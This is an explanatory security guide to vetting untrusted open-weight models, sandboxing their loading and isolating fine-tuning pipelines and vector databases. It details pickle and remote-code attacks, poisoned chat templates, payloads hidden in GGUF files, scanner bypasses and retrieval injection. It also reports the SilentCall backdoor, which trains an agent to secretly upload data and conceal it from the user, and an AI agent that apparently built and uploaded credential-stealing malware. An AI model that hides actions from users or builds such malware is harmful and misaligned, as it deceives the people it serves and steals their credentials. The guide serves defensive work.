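# Testing untrusted AI models in a sandbox, and isolating training pipelines and vector databases

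## What can go wrong with outside models and data

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them to predict text. During training, a program runs text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Most organisations can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they start from one that someone else has trained. Many developers publish their weights (such models are "open-weight"), usually on a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download models. The largest is Hugging Face, which hosts more than 1.8 million models according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

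A model is untrusted when its user cannot vouch for its maker, its training data or its files. Most untrusted models are probably fine, but it is hard to tell from a download page which ones are. It is also hard to tell whether training examples written by customers, or files in a shared folder that hundreds of employees can edit, are safe. OWASP (2026), a security nonprofit, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition has separate entries for supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in the databases that models search.

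### What arrives in a download

A downloaded model is a folder of files. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (Wu, 2026) lists the usual contents: a README, a configuration file, settings for generating text, some tokenizer files, the weights (split across several large files, with an index) and sometimes Python code. Most people never open these files individually. Hugging Face's *Philosophy* page explains that Transformers, its standard software library for such models, has a common loading command that fetches and loads each component.

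The weights make up nearly all of a model's size, and their file format matters for safety. Pickle, Python's own storage format, contains instructions that run when the file loads. Safetensors holds only numbers and their description, which rules out running code from the file, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026). GGUF is a single-file format for programs that run models on local machines. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

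The configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as the 32 layers and vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in Wu's example. Tokens are the numbered fragments of text that a model works with. Hugging Face describes this file as the blueprint, but it doesn't contain the code that performs the model's calculations. The Transformers library already has that code for well-known designs. For an unusual design, the publisher supplies it as Python files, and loading the model with "trust_remote_code" switched on downloads and runs them. The setting is off by default, and Hugging Face tells users to enable it only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

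The tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so a small script called the chat template turns each conversation into such a sequence, with markers for where each speaker starts and stops. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide compares two models that different teams fine-tuned from the same base. One needs instruction markers around each user message and the other needs a speaker label in front of it, and the wrong markers make either model drastically worse. Publishers therefore ship a template with each chat model, and every conversation passes through it.

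### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Few organisations use a downloaded model unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program measures how low a probability the model assigned to the desired reply, calculates which way to move each weight to make that reply more likely, and moves it slightly. The training pipeline is the chain of programs that collects and cleans the examples, trains the model, tests it and stores the result.

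Many teams save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They keep an original weight matrix W fixed and learn a correction to it, so the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, they have 131,072 entries together, less than 1% as many. The correction, called an adapter, is small enough to share as a separate file, and people publish adapters on hubs as they do whole models.

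Fine-tuning is an awkward way to supply facts that change every week, so organisations use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for those, in which software fetches passages when a question comes in and the model answers from them. The software splits documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector database stores the embeddings along with the passages. The software converts each question into an embedding too, retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt with the question.

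NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many attacks on language-model applications to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The model therefore receives an order in a pasted passage in much the same form as an order from the user.

### Malicious files and malicious behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) starts from the fact that a model consists of weights and code, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the weights causes very different harms from tampering with the code.

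A malicious model file contains code that runs when a program loads the model, or sometimes later, when the model first runs. The code has the same permissions as the program that opened the file, so if an engineer loads the model from an ordinary work account, the code can do whatever that account can do. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) breaks such attacks into basic abilities, including reading files (such as those containing passwords), writing files to plant more code, and receiving commands over the network.

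Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They loaded and ran the models and recorded what they did to the machine. They found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or roughly one in 2,600 models from that site. They class only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave its author remote control of the victim's computer and had been downloaded 108 times in its three days on the site before they caught it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out. The true count may well be higher, because their tool reports only harm that it observes. In an earlier test, it missed payloads written for Windows because it ran them on Linux.

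A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met, so it needs no malicious instructions in any file. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built one into an agent, a model whose output includes commands that the surrounding software carries out. They generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two versions of each. In one version, the system date fell before 2026 and the agent did only its job. In the other, the date was 2026 and the agent did its job but also issued one command to upload data to outside storage, which stood in for the theft of the user's credentials. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both.

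The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on the mixture. In the main test, the agents performed the upload in at least 99.6% of conversations dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of the others, and no reply mentioned it. The original model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. So the agents had learned from the examples not to mention the upload, although nobody had rewarded them for leaving it out.

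Benchmarks did little to reveal the poisoning. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged within one percentage point of the original. The smaller ones lost about six points, which a careful user might notice, but harmless fine-tuning also lowers some scores, so a drop is weak evidence of poisoning. A firm also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

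A file scanner will find nothing in the SilentCall weights if they are saved as safetensors, because the file contains no instructions. A poisoned copy has the same layout and number of values as a clean one, and only the values differ. NIST therefore treats scanning as helpful against ordinary software risks and calls for new methods to find poisoned weights.

A pickle file can open a connection to an attacker's server and then load harmless weights. The attacker's code runs before testing begins, and the model then passes every behavioural test because nothing is wrong with its weights.

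A bad result does carry over, in practice. Nobody should trust the weights of a publisher who hid code in the files. A clean result for one harm is simply no evidence about the other. (The chat template fits neither category neatly: it is a file that a person can read, but a malicious one can do its damage through the text it feeds to the model.)

### Where outsiders get in: one firm's assistant

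A firm that sells accounting software might build an assistant for its support staff by downloading an open-weight model from a hub, fine-tuning it on two years of support tickets, and connecting it to an internal store of manuals, policies and meeting notes.

Write access is permission to add, change or delete items. The firm gives its customers write access only to the ticket form, but a program copies their tickets into the training data. Customers can therefore indirectly add to the training data and, through it, influence the model's weights. A list of accounts and permissions would not show this. To find it, someone has to trace the content from where it starts to where it ends up.

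A trust boundary is a point where content from people the firm cannot vouch for enters a part of the system that relies on it. NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and the firm has a trust boundary for each of these: the model, the training data, the documents a model reads while in use, and the questions put to it.

The model's publisher controls what is in the downloaded folder. Any code in it could access everything available to the program that loads it, such as saved passwords, source code and the office network. The weights can affect other systems only through what the firm's software does with the model's output. Their possible effect is small if a person reads a draft answer and large if the assistant can send email or run commands.

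Data poisoning means placing chosen items in training data or a document store to change what a model does. A customer could attempt it by filing tickets. If the attack worked, it would affect every member of staff who uses the fine-tuned model until the firm replaced the weights.

The document store has the most contributors. Employees edit it, contractors may too, and automatic imports can bring in text from email or the web. A planted passage needs no training to take effect. Once the database indexes it, it can influence any answer for which the software retrieves it. Schneider (2026) observes in *RAG security* that security teams tend to filter what users type but let documents through unfiltered because they regard them as internal. Schneider's example is Slack, the workplace chat service. In August 2024, researchers showed that someone with an account in a company's workspace could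 post instructions in a public channel. When Slack's AI assistant retrieved the post to answer a colleague, it could produce a link that leaked data from the colleague's conversation. Slack patched the flaw on the day it acknowledged the report and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Finally, support staff type the questions, but they will often paste in a customer's words. Pasted text can also trigger a backdoor. A backdoor set to activate on a certain date needs no further action from its maker, but one triggered by a phrase needs somebody to give the model that phrase, and a pasted message or a shared document would be enough.

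Least privilege means limiting each person's or program's permissions to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" (NIST, *least privilege*). The program that first loads the model needs to read one folder and use a graphics processor, but it doesn't need an engineer's passwords, the customer database or the internet. The firm can enforce these limits with a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks, devices and credentials the code inside can reach. Outbound access, meaning the network destinations that the code can contact directly or through another service, deserves particular care because it gives stolen data a way out.

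Later steps in the pipeline should also have only the access they need. The program that exports tickets should be able to read them and add them to a holding area, but it should not be able to change or delete data that someone has already approved. The firm saves approved data as a snapshot, a copy that nobody can change. It also records the snapshot's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so that it can detect any later change. The assistant only needs to read the vector database, so it gets no permission to write to it. A bad ticket or document can still get in under these rules, but it can affect much less.

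### The order of work

Loading a model can run code hidden in its files, so the firm checks the files first. It can test the model's behaviour only after loading it, so it runs those tests inside the sandbox. The firm applies the data controls before approval because fine-tuning produces new weights, which it must test again before anyone signs them off.

| Step | What the firm does | What this is meant to catch or limit |
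|---|---|---|
| Check the files | Confirms the source and hashes, scans for code, reads the chat template | Malicious files, before anything runs |
| Load them in a sandbox | Loads the model without credentials or outbound access | Code that the scan missed |
| Test behaviour | Looks for triggers and watches the model's actions as well as its replies | Backdoors in the weights |
| Restrict writes | Decides who may change training data and documents, and freezes approved snapshots | Data poisoning |
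| Isolate workers | Runs each program that processes data or trains models in its own restricted environment | Spread from one compromised program to the rest |
| Approve | Signs off one exact combination of model, data and index | Changes that nobody reviewed |
| Recover | Removes the bad item, returns to a clean snapshot, then retrains or rebuilds the index | Damage from whatever got through |

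## How a model download can run code or carry hidden instructions

A model download can run code on the accounting firm's machines through a pickle file, Python files in the repository, or a bug in the software that loads the model. It can also include a chat template that adds instructions to conversations.

### Pickle files

A program can save a table of numbers by writing out the numbers. Python objects vary much more, so a pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding an object, and the loader carries them out.

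The loader is a stack machine, a simple kind of computer that keeps its working values in a pile and adds or removes them only at the top. To rebuild the complex number 3 + 4i, it does roughly the following:

1. Look up Python's function for making complex numbers and put it on the pile.
2. Put 3 on the pile, then 4.
3. Replace the two numbers with a single pair, (3, 4).
4. Take the pair and the function off the pile, call the function with the pair, and put the result on top.
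5. Stop and return whatever is on top.

The lookup is dangerous because the file gives the function's name as text, and the ordinary loader accepts almost any function that Python can find on the machine. These include functions that delete files or run system commands. If a file names one of them, the loader calls it as it would any other. This happens during loading, so the user can't inspect the loaded object first.

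A program can also list the steps in a pickle without carrying them out. Many scanners do this, with mixed results. heise's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that Hugging Face's checks did not flag as unsafe, apparently because one scanner did not recognise the file as a pickle.

A restricted loader is a stronger defence. PyTorch, the library that many models run on, has one that permits only a short list of functions, enough to rebuild ordinary weights, and has used it by default since version 2.6. The protection is lost if someone turns the setting off to load an old file or opens the file with Python's ordinary loader.

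### Code that comes with the model

When a model needs its publisher's own code, an entry in the configuration file maps a standard component, such as the model itself, to a Python file in the repository. If trust_remote_code is on, the Transformers library imports that file, which runs the publisher's code before the library reads any weights. This happens even if the weights are in safetensors format.

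Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has a similar arrangement. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library reads a configuration file to see which components to set up. If the file names custom code and the user hasn't switched trust_remote_code on, loading should stop with an error. The error message links to the code so that the user can read it before deciding whether to allow it.

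This design is sensible, but it works only if the library detects every case where a repository's code is about to run. In 2026, researchers disclosed several cases that it missed.

The most serious flaw was in Transformers. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how a single entry in a model's configuration file could run an attacker's code even with trust_remote_code off (CVE-2026-4372). The code ran when the victim loaded the model with the ordinary command, and no warning appeared. Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x as vulnerable, a period of about six months from 29 August 2025 to the release of the fixed version on 4 March 2026.

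The flaw worked only on machines that also had an optional package called kernels, but Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, says the package is common on machines that run models on graphics processors. Underhill adds that an attacker could have stolen credentials, including those for cloud services and the keys for logging in to other machines. Even organisations that had followed Hugging Face's own security guidance were affected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

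The Diffusers library, which people download about seven million times a month, checked for custom code while downloading a repository but loaded that code later, in a separate step with its own rules for finding it. Anything that the loading step treated as code but the check did not would run without the user's approval. Zaban and Shani reported two flaws with this cause, and another researcher reported three variants.

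One of the flaws involved a file name that only the loading step recognised. Another arose because the library fetched and checked the configuration file, then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could get code past the check. In Zaban and Shani's tests the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, so an attack on one particular person would almost certainly fail. But the publisher of a popular model could briefly make the change, undo it, and repeat this until the change fell between the two requests for some of the many downloads. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), a public record of the timing flaw, lists exploitation only at the proof-of-concept stage.

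The variants that involved local copies are more worrying for a careful firm. The check was part of the download function, so the library skipped it when someone loaded a model from a folder on their own disk. Our accounting firm might well download a model once, store it on an internal server and have everyone load it from there, which is otherwise good practice. Hugging Face closed the gaps in version 0.38.0, at the end of April 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

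Transformers could also run code that the user had not reviewed. Suppose an engineer reads a repository's code, finds it harmless and switches trust_remote_code on. Zaban and Shani found that in some cases the library could then fetch a newer version of the code than the one it had started with. It printed a warning about the change but ran the new code anyway. The engineer can avoid this by specifying the exact version of the repository to load, for the code as well as the weights.

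CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that one function in versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking whether the user trusted it. If the user refused, the library did not run the file but left it in a folder of saved code, and CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might use it. There was no patch when the notice came out on 1 September 2026. CERT/CC advised people to avoid using the function with untrusted repositories and to inspect or clear the folder from time to time.

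Leaving trust_remote_code off and keeping both libraries up to date is still worthwhile, but a library option doesn't isolate untrusted code. The check runs inside the same program as the code it should stop, so any code it misses gets all of that program's permissions. A sandbox restricts everything inside it, regardless of where it came from.

Jeremy Powell, head of security at the log management company Sumo Logic, took a similar view when quoted in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). He said the defences that mattered now were "the unglamorous ones", and named control of outbound traffic, separation between systems and careful handling of credentials. The firm should therefore load an unfamiliar model in a sandbox even when the option is off and the weights are in safetensors.

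### GGUF files and hidden text in chat templates

People who run models on their own machines mostly use the GGUF file format. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counted more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and about 88% of them were in this format. (Quantized models store their weights less precisely to use less memory.) Third parties redistribute many of these files, so the model's developer often did not make the GGUF file.

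*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the layout of a GGUF file. The file starts with a header and a metadata table, which holds settings such as the chat template. The tensor table comes next and records the location of each tensor, which is a block of numbers such as a weight matrix. After some padding, the weights fill the rest of the file.

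None of these parts contains instructions for the computer the way a pickle does, but the program that reads the file can still have bugs. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports on ten vulnerabilities, including critical memory-safety flaws, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models. With such a flaw, malformed input can make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch, and in the worst case an attacker can use this to run code.

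The chat template does contain a very limited program, written in Jinja, a small language that can insert text, repeat a block for each message and test conditions. A malicious template can check whether the user's message contains a certain phrase and, if so, add a paragraph to the text that the model receives. The chat window shows only the user's message and the model's reply, so the user never sees the addition.

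The template also produces the markers that separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages, so it can put the operator's markers around the added paragraph. The model then receives that paragraph in the same form as a real operator instruction. A passage planted in a document store usually doesn't get those markers, because the software inserts it as reference material.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the technique in July 2025. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) then measured it on 18 models and four of the programs that run them, changing only the template, not the weights. The output was compromised only when a message contained the trigger phrase, so testing with ordinary questions would miss this backdoor, just as it would miss one in the weights.

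A poisoned template is much easier to find than a backdoor because a person can read it. Pillar Security complains that hardly anyone does, since people don't think of templates as code that affects security. A publisher can also make the hub's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so the firm should extract the template from the file it will use.

The firm can also replace the template with one it has reviewed. A good template can improve a model's defences. Pillar Security tried one that removed fake markers from users' messages, together with a system prompt that emphasised safety. Across seven models, the combination improved the refusal rate for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) by 12.5% on average.

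Running code on the machine through a template is harder, because most programs fill in templates with a restricted version of Jinja that has no access to the operating system. Versions of llama-cpp-python (a Python package for running GGUF models) before 0.2.72 had a flaw that let a template run code as soon as the model loaded. JFrog, a software security company, describes this as the only publicly known case for GGUF files. Any server that fills in templates with the ordinary, unrestricted version of Jinja is still at risk.

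### Bytes after the last tensor

GGUF has another hiding place. The tensor table gives the position and size of every tensor, so a program can calculate where the weights end:

end of weights = start of the weight section + end of the farthest tensor

Suppose the weight section starts 6 million bytes into a file and the farthest tensor ends 4,700 million bytes after that. The file should be about 4,706 million bytes long, apart from a little padding. If it is 11 million bytes longer, someone has added data. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts that the table lists, so they ignore the extra bytes and give no warning, and the model behaves exactly as it would without them.

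The safetensors loader rejects a model file that has a program attached to the end. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists where each tensor starts and ends. The loader checks that the listed tensors fill the rest of the file, with no gaps or leftover data, and rejects any file that fails this check.

An attacker can hide data in the weights instead. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 research project that wrote malware into the least significant bits of the weights. Either kind of hidden data does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

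Safetensors doesn't protect against a harmful chat template, because the template is stored separately from the weights, usually in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. The loading software applies the template whatever format the weights are in. A firm that accepts a model because "it's safetensors" has checked only the format of the weights, not the other files in the folder.

### What Malspark found in November 2026

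Attackers have now used both hiding places together. On 26 November 2026, Malspark, the security project Düzgün writes for, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a file several times.

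An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, both advertised as versions of well-known models with the usual restrictions removed. Each file had a Windows program attached after the last tensor. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program could, among other things, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

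When Mir2k uploaded the models, on 22 and 24 November, their templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced both templates. From then on, the models started every reply with a line of commands. If a user pasted that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, it would extract and run the hidden program. A review on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with the templates, which is one reason to check again after every update. The two models account for 1,946 of the downloads. Copies from before the change contain the hidden program but not the template that leads a user to run it.

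The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. It published three identical copies of a small model. When a user's message contained the phrase "What is", the model's template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Such a common phrase would trigger the attack constantly, so the attackers can't have been trying very hard to stay hidden. Malspark could not recover the rest of the attack.

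None of the five models did harm just by being loaded. The Mir2k attack needed a person to paste a command, and the timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run commands. In an assistant that only drafts replies, the timdedid template would do little more than spoil some answers.

Malspark's five in 226,310 is about one GGUF repository in 45,000. Ali and Case found two instances of real-world malware, or about one in 52,500 of the Hugging Face models they scanned. I wouldn't read much into how close these rates are, since the studies looked for different things and both rest on very few cases. Malspark also counted only what was online on one day, so it would have missed anything Hugging Face had already removed.

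Hugging Face soon disabled all five repositories, but this didn't remove the copies people already had. One copy was on Ollama, another service for sharing models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found it still available there on 29 November, with 173 downloads and a hash that matched the malicious file's.

### Credential theft by an AI agent's models

Two days before Malspark's scan, JFrog caught an attack that combined several of these routes. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report, "The Agent That Robbed Itself". On 24 November a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run if a user loaded the model with trust_remote_code on. Two pickle files contained the same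 malicious code, and the chat template was written to break out of the restricted version of Jinja.

The code collected passwords and keys from the settings that programs keep in memory, along with the credentials that a program uses on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run software together). It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This theft would have worked even if a firm allowed its model servers to contact only Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the site but blocking uploads.

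JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the malicious code on its own machine. The code published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which allowed JFrog to trace the attack to the agent. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

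Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name. This one contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. A scanner that looks for malicious pickles has nothing to examine in such a repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of any real victim.

The attack was fairly simple, and ordinary precautions would have stopped it. PyTorch's default loader blocks the pickles, Transformers' restricted template engine blocks the attempted escape, and the Python files run only if the user turns on trust_remote_code. But an agent can easily produce variations, and during the six months of the Transformers flaw, an attacker wouldn't have needed the user to turn on any setting.

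The table lists what each kind of file can do. Any of the weight formats can also hold a backdoor, which only tests of the model's behaviour might reveal.

| Format or file | What can execute | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any function the file names, if the ordinary loader opens it | PyTorch's restricted loader blocks most of this, until someone turns it off or uses another loader |
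| Python files in the repository | Anything, once trust_remote_code is on | Flaws in the library can run them with the option off |
| Configuration file | Nothing by itself | It can point the library to code, and in some Transformers versions one entry was enough to run it |
| GGUF | Nothing by design, apart from the template's limited logic | A harmful template, a program hidden after the last tensor, and bugs in the software that reads the file |
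| Safetensors | Nothing by design | A harmful template or Python code elsewhere in the same folder, and data hidden in the weights |
| Chat template | Text insertion and simple conditions, or Python code if the server uses unrestricted Jinja | Instructions that the user never sees, which an agent may carry out |

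## Checking the source and scanning the files

Before any program loads the model, the accounting firm can check who published the files, which version they are, and whether anyone has changed them since publication. It does these checks first because they take little effort. It then leaves out the files it doesn't need and scans the rest.

### The publisher, the version and the hash

A model's name is poor evidence of who made it, because anyone can upload a copy under a familiar name. In the Open Source Security Foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which several Hugging Face accounts offer. One account is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that the name isn't enough. The firm should therefore follow the link from the developer's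 own website instead of searching the hub for the model's name. If it wants a GGUF version made by a third party, it has to trust that party as well as the developer.

A repository can also change after the firm has checked it. A script that specifies a model only by name downloads the version the publisher uploaded last. Hugging Face gives every version of a repository its own identifier. Including that identifier in the script, which engineers call pinning, means the script downloads the same version every time. A label such as "main" doesn't pin the version, because it moves to each new one. A firm that had pinned one of the Mir2k models on 25 November would have kept the model's clean template, but the file would still have contained the hidden Windows program.

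Next, the firm computes a hash of each file and stores it with the identifier. The usual hash function, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the file's hash later matches the stored one, the file hasn't changed.

A matching hash shows only that the file is identical to the one the expected hash was computed from, not that it is safe. If the firm copied the expected hash from the page where it downloaded the file, an attacker who had taken over that page could have replaced both.

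### What a signature adds

A signature connects the hashes to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program uses the private key to compute a signature for a piece of data, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that data. Nobody can make a signature that passes this check without the private key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for doing this with models. The publisher's program hashes every file in the model's folder, puts the names and hashes in a list, and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the model itself stays as it was. To verify it, the firm's program does the following:

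1. Hash each downloaded file.
2. Compare the results with the signed list, and stop if a file is missing, altered or extra.
3. Check the signature on the list.
4. Check that the signer is the publisher the firm expected.

Without the last check, a valid signature from a stranger would pass. IBM's instructions for its Granite models therefore have the user specify the expected signer's email address and the login service that verifies it.

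Private keys can leak, so OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a signing service that doesn't require publishers to look after a private key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log.

None of this shows that the signer is honest or careful. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the systems that trained it. In the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model from which the training then resumed. A signature on the finished model would still have been valid. The researchers who made the SilentCall backdoor could also have signed their weights. If a signed model turns out to be malicious, the firm at least knows who signed it and can distrust that signer's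 other models.

Adoption is patchy. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tools in April 2025 and version 1.1, which added support for hardware security keys, around October. In July 2026 Maruseac said version 1.2 would come out soon. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signs every Granite 4.0 model it puts on Hugging Face.

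OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the upload software signs each model in the uploader's name and the hub verifies the signature and displays the result. The signature shows which account uploaded the files, but not whether they are the same files that training produced, since the uploader could have altered them before uploading.

Maruseac still counts hubs, libraries such as PyTorch and download tools such as Ollama among the places where signing needs wider adoption, so the firm will often find no signature. A missing signature is no reason for suspicion. A planned version 2 would put many signed statements about a model in one file, for example that someone made it by quantizing another model. This would help buyers of GGUF files see which original model the converter claims to have started from.

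### Which files to download

Kellas and colleagues found that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place. Some people who fine-tune recent models, such as Llama 4 and Qwen3, also add a pickle file that records their training settings. A firm that only wants to run the model needs neither file. It should list the files it wants and download only those. These are usually the safetensors weights and their index, the configuration, the tokenizer files and the chat template. It should also set the loading program to accept only safetensors, since some programs load a pickle file if they find nothing else.

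Requiring safetensors prevents pickle attacks, which only work if someone loads a pickle, and some engineers would say that is enough. The rule is also getting easier to follow. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Kellas and colleagues reported 44.9% for March 2025, but they included older repositories, so comparing the two figures exaggerates how fast pickle is disappearing.

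Plenty of important models still exist only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded in March 2025. Many do specialised jobs such as processing speech or recognising objects in images, so the accounting firm might come across one if it wanted to transcribe support calls. The firm could convert the file to safetensors, but it would have to load the pickle first, so the conversion has to take place inside the sandbox.

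Nor does safetensors protect against a bad configuration file, a malicious chat template or a backdoor in the weights.

### How scanners and restricted loaders decide

Pickle scanners read the names of the functions in a file without running it, and they differ mainly in how they judge those names. (For a GGUF file, the firm compares the file's length with its tensor table and reads the template.)

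ModelScan, an open-source tool, has a list of forbidden functions, or denylist, and flags any file that names one. Python itself has only a few obviously dangerous functions, but many ordinary functions in other libraries call them internally, and no denylist covers all of those. Fickling instead has a list of permitted functions, or allowlist, and flags everything else. It misses much less, but it also flags nearly all harmless models, because they use functions from so many libraries.

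PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge any function that appears on neither. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle files in the sample that Qin and colleagues collected, and had labelled about a third of them (2,998) "caution". *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people see so many warnings about harmless files that they stop reading them. Even people who do read the warnings may be unable to judge the risk, because a function's name often doesn't show what an attacker could do with it.

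PyTorch's restricted loader, called weights-only mode, applies an allowlist while the file loads. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that this loader blocks. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

When the loader blocks a model, the easy solution is to turn the protection off, and some libraries do this for the user. Flair, a library for processing text, turns it off because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. An engineer who loads a Flair model loses the protection without changing any setting.

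Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid this choice. A Flair model should need only the functions that Flair's own code uses to rebuild such a model, so PickleBall works out a separate allowlist for each library:

1. Start from the library's definition of the kind of model the user expects to load.
2. Note the functions that rebuild it and the types of all its parts.
3. Do the same for each part, until nothing new turns up.
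4. Write out two lists, one of what a file may look up and a shorter one of what it may call.

For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. If a model looks up anything else, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and stops with an error only if something tries to use that placeholder. A model with odd but unused metadata can therefore still load. Producing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library.

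The PickleBall paper compares its tool with three others on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. One of the three, ModelTracer, loads the model and monitors its system calls, so it should run in a sandbox.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist of functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Denylist of actions during loading | 40 | 0 |
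| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |

A single image-recognition library accounted for 36 of PickleBall's 51 failures, largely because its models refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. Setting up PickleBall requires knowing which library a model belongs to, and the researchers had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

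### How attacks get past the lists

A scanner has to find the pickle data in a model file before it can check it. Model libraries can open compressed files, archives, and archives inside other archives. Liu and colleagues found 22 such routes to pickle data in five common libraries. They put an obviously malicious payload on each route and tested four scanners, including two that run on Hugging Face. All four scanners missed the payload on 19 of the 22 routes.

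Scanners can also crash on a malformed file that the model library still loads. The researchers found nine ways to cause this, and seven of them got past all four scanners. They also collected 133 lesser-known functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of them.

The firm can deal with crashes by rejecting any file that the scanner didn't finish checking. It depends on the software's developers to address the other gaps. Protect AI improved its scanner, and the Keras library closed one of the routes. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo library but put off a decision on another for a year, because closing it would have made the software unusable.

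*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes a way around allowlists. An allowlist permits components by name, so it is safe only if the code installed under those names is safe. In the most effective of the paper's three attacks, the victim installs an extra package that replaces a trusted Python component. The model file then calls that component by its usual, permitted name.

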